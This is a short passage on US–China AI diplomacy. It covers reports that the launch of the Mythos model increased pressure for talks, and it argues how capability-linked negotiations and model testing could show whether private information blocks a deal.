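The launch of Mythos, a sudden and visible advance, seems to have helped bring the two rivals into talks instead of driving them apart, which goes somewhat against the pessimistic view. Analysts told Reuters in May that the launch had increased the pressure on both governments to talk, as Republic World's *Trump–Xi Summit Puts AI Rivalry in Spotlight Amid Mythos Model Shockwaves* reported. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University in Shanghai suspects that concrete joint steps may also need "some accident or crisis".

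Negotiations between the two governments over something tied to capability, such as chips in return for limits on training, would be more informative. If the United States let Chinese testers measure its best unreleased models and the deal still failed, ignorance of those models could hardly be the main reason. If talks had failed before the tests and succeeded soon afterwards on similar terms, the case that private information had blocked a deal would be much stronger.
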